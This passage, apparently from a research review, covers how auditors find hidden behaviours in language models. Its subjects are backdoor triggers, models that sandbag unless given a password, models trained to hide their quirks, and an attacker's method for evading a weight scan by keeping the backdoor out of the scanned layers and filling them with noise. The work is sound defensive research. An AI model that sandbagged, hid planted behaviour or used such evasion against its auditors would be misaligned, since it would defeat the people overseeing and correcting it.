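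A behaviour can be rare even though the model constantly uses the parts that produce it. An auditor who tested Gaperon on ordinary French would activate many of the heads involved in the language switch but learn nothing about the Latin phrase that triggers it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers work the same way. A harmful behaviour may require new abilities, whereas a language switch uses only those the model already has.

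Detecting a trigger inside a model also does not necessarily identify what controls the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon and looked for entries that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In one layer of the 8B model, the best detectors of the French and German triggers were equally accurate, with an F1 of 0.946. Artificially activating selected entries made up to 95% of clean prompts continue in French, but at most 7% in German.

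Entries from attention and feed-forward layers were often good detectors but controlled almost nothing, while some from the residual stream did control the switch. Deleting a reliable detector may therefore leave the behaviour intact. Antoun and colleagues also knew the triggers when they selected the entries, whereas an auditor wouldn't.

### Searching for an unknown cue

Several newer methods look for a hidden behaviour without knowing its cue. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a second model that has learned to imitate its ordinary activity:

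1. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. They run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts.
3. For each prompt, they add up the differences between the two models' activations over all layers.
4. They read the prompts with the largest differences.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the cue, so the imitator never learns the suspect's response to it. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while prompts that came close to the trigger scored 3.7. The gap was much smaller for a political bias that appeared only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Trigger prompts for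 that bias scored 7.0, and prompts close to the trigger scored 3.7.

This reduces the coverage problem, because a prompt near the trigger can be enough to raise suspicion, but the test set still has to contain such a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of test prompts without giving it the triggers. They also specified a few groups themselves that were close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would include them. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is an arbitrary string of characters.

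Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner instead tries to make the model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorised in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass that test about one time in 18. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this in a backdoored model of their own.

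The same analysis describes linear probes, simple classifiers on a model's activations, that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning an input containing the cue scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But such a probe can react only once the cue is in the input, so it is useful for monitoring a deployed model and doesn't help an auditor find the cue beforehand.

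An audit can avoid the problem of testing enough inputs by examining the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic from the weights of a fine-tuned model and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

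An attacker who knew the method reduced this to 0 of 16 by keeping the backdoor out of the layers that the scan examines and filling those layers with noise, without weakening the backdoor. In the eight models trained with a penalty against detection, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights, but Khilar's rule for combining the places no longer picked it out.

### Blind audits

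In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from the system that rated its answers. The teams used sparse autoencoders along with several other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped.

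The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder auditing exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team trained two of five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To mislead the auditors, it gave the other three, which were harmless, odd habits such as piling up double negatives.

The auditing team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception to the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and flagging all three harmless models. The probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team didn't know which readings to trust.

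In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. One worked example from a test was enough to restore both underperforming models to full performance without the password. Training can therefore bring out an ability even when the auditor doesn't have the input that triggers it. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing underperformance than for identifying the underperforming models.

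Five models and one auditing team are too few to give a reliable success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

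| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 35.5% |
| raw text for the model to continue, in many versions | no | 58.0% |
| the model writes the user's messages, in many versions | no | 53.2% |
| forced openings for the model's answers, in many versions | no | 51.6% |
| steering the activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second model to generate varied inputs, so they address coverage directly. The clearest case was a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped. When the agent had the model write user messages, the model produced the rare cue itself by writing users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14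 of 16 on another.

The five tools that work on a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered average success by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt results partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults.

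Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. They raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, because the agent got ideas for questions from entries related to regulation. But generating varied answer openings led to success in 15 of 16 runs. A more capable agent might use the internal tools better, since Haiku often had relevant evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion.

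A planted behaviour may also be easier to detect than one that arises in normal training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. How well four tools for inspecting a model's internals could detect a quirk still varied greatly. Quirks were often among the hardest to detect in models that had acquired them during a realistic part of their original training.

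Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary use instead of planting it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating model renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused Gemma to get the arithmetic wrong.

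Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into questions. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions over those it made from the transcript alone. The result was the same when two other models made the predictions.

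The earlier successes probably relied on the tendency of narrow fine-tuning to leave a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, which lets an auditor look for whatever doesn't belong. They may not extend to errors like Gemma's, whose cause was in the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but only 0.6% of one tool's relevant outputs included the causal link between them. The experiment excluded tools that intervene in the model, such as ablation, because they come too close to running the edit itself, so its results don't count against removal experiments.

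### Could routing or sparsity serve as a warning?

Input-dependent use also suggests signals that an auditor could calculate for every prompt with little compute and without knowing what to look for. One is the router's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 texts and found that the routers of mixture-of-experts models became less confident. They propose that a router learns to respond to the directions in which ordinary hidden states vary, and that scrambled text has less of its variation along those directions.

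In the earlier example of a four-expert layer, the top expert has a probability of 54%, calculated from all four scores. If an unfamiliar text halved every score, that probability would fall to 39%, but the layer would still run the same two experts. An auditor who records the probabilities can therefore detect a change that would not appear in a list of selected experts.

But shuffled text is easy to recognise without a router. A planted cue is usually a small addition to a normal prompt, and the cue appeared many times in training. There is therefore little reason to expect it to lower confidence, and nobody has shown that it does.

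The second candidate is how concentrated a representation is. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) take the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token of a prompt, and calculate how much of its total squared size lies in the largest 10% of its numbers. For example, if there are ten numbers, one 3 and nine 1s, their squares add up to 18 and the largest contributes 9, so the result is 50%. This measure differs from the share of feed-forward units that are active. The concentration rose with harder mathematics problems, more answer options, longer text and statements that contradicted what the model had learned.

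The trend is clear over thousands of prompts but weak for any single one. Jin, Yin and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁷ on 10,000 mathematics problems, but a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce that value in a sample of that size. A long document or a hard sum would also raise the signal, even if neither contained anything hidden.

The evidence for a link to unfamiliarity, rather than difficulty, comes mainly from a small model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on artificial facts. In that model, the largest 5% of the numbers held 29.6% of the total for memorised facts and 30.1% for unfamiliar combinations. If familiar patterns become less concentrated with training, as Jin, Yin and colleagues argue, a thoroughly trained trigger might look more ordinary than a difficult question without a trigger.

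Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a signal flags 90% of the prompts that use our 1-in-100,000 part and 1% of all others. Out of a million prompts, it flags nine of the ten that use the part and about 10,000 that don't. The signal can still save an auditor a lot of reading. For a 95% chance of seeing the part in use, the auditor needs to read about 3,300 flagged answers, instead of 300,000 unfiltered ones. The computer still has to process about 330,000 prompts to find those flagged answers, so the signal does not improve coverage.

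### Using records of rarely used parts

Auditors could also record which parts of a network a test has used and direct later tests at the rest. Whole experts are a poor unit for this, because load balancing keeps them all in use and a short label for an expert may hide unrelated functions. Neurons or weight components would be more informative. With a decomposition like that of Bushnaq and colleagues, an auditor could list the components that were not needed for any test prompt, search a large collection of text for inputs that do need them, and add those inputs to the test.

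This would at least replace blind sampling with a list of things to look for, and many components do respond to recognisable inputs. Three findings limit what to expect from it:

- Gaperon's trigger uses heads that ordinary text also uses, so no head in the overlap would appear on a list of unused parts.
- Two decompositions of the same model can give quite different lists of components.
- Routing on a prompt is a poor guide to routing in the answer, so the record would have to include the text that the model writes.

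To find a trigger, it would be better in principle to record which pairs or groups of parts are used together, because only the combination may be rare. But there are too many combinations for this to be practical unless something else narrows them down first. Security researchers cited by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick have also found that routing records can reveal information about what users asked, so a developer would have to protect these records as carefully as the conversations themselves.

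### Explanations and audits that don't carry over

An explanation derived from one prompt is only a hypothesis about how the model handles other prompts. For example, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for recalling the first object in a list largely failed at recalling the eighth. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition only partly meets the condition for combining single-prompt explanations into a general one.

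An explanation of a model's behaviour should predict what happens when the prompt changes, and an auditor can test it by changing the prompt, as with the renamed parameters in Karvonen and colleagues' example. They estimate that a full investigation by Claude Opus costs one or two dollars. When they trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

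Developers often alter a model after testing it, and an audit of the original may not hold for the altered version. Pruning, for example, often relies on a sample of text to decide what to delete. Losing a behaviour that matters on 1 prompt in 100,000 would change average accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a test on ordinary prompts. Whether a pruned model keeps even a common skill can depend on the sample, as Zhou and colleagues found with programming, and a safeguard against a rare request could disappear in the same way.

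Quantising stores the weights with fewer digits, which slightly changes the result of every multiplication. The errors are usually small and spread out in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts layer they can also change which experts run. Expert 4 in the earlier example had the router vector (0.19, 0.4) and just missed selection, with a score of 0.99 against expert 3's 1.00. Rounding every number in the router vectors to the nearest 0.25 changes expert 4's vector to (0.25, 0.5) and raises its score to 1.25. The other three vectors don't change, so expert 4 replaces expert 3. Real quantisation is much finer, and developers can keep the router at higher precision, but rounding in earlier layers still changes the vector that the router receives.

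Compression might remove a hidden behaviour, expose it or leave it unchanged. Antoun and colleagues list pruning among the established defences against backdoors, and Haselhorst and colleagues cite work in which random noise in a model's weights revealed concealed abilities. Rounding the weights also adds noise, so it might have a similar effect. This is an inference from related experiments, and it doesn't justify assuming that a compressed model is safer or more dangerous than the original.

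Distillation trains a new model on another's outputs. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, the new models generally showed a quirk about as often as the models they learned from, but tools that examine a model's internals were far less able to detect it. A developer who has audited the internals of a large model therefore can't rely on the same tools to find the same problem in a smaller copy. The safest practice is to repeat the audit on the version that users will get, at the same numerical precision and with the same serving software, because unstable routing can make the same weights behave slightly differently on different systems.
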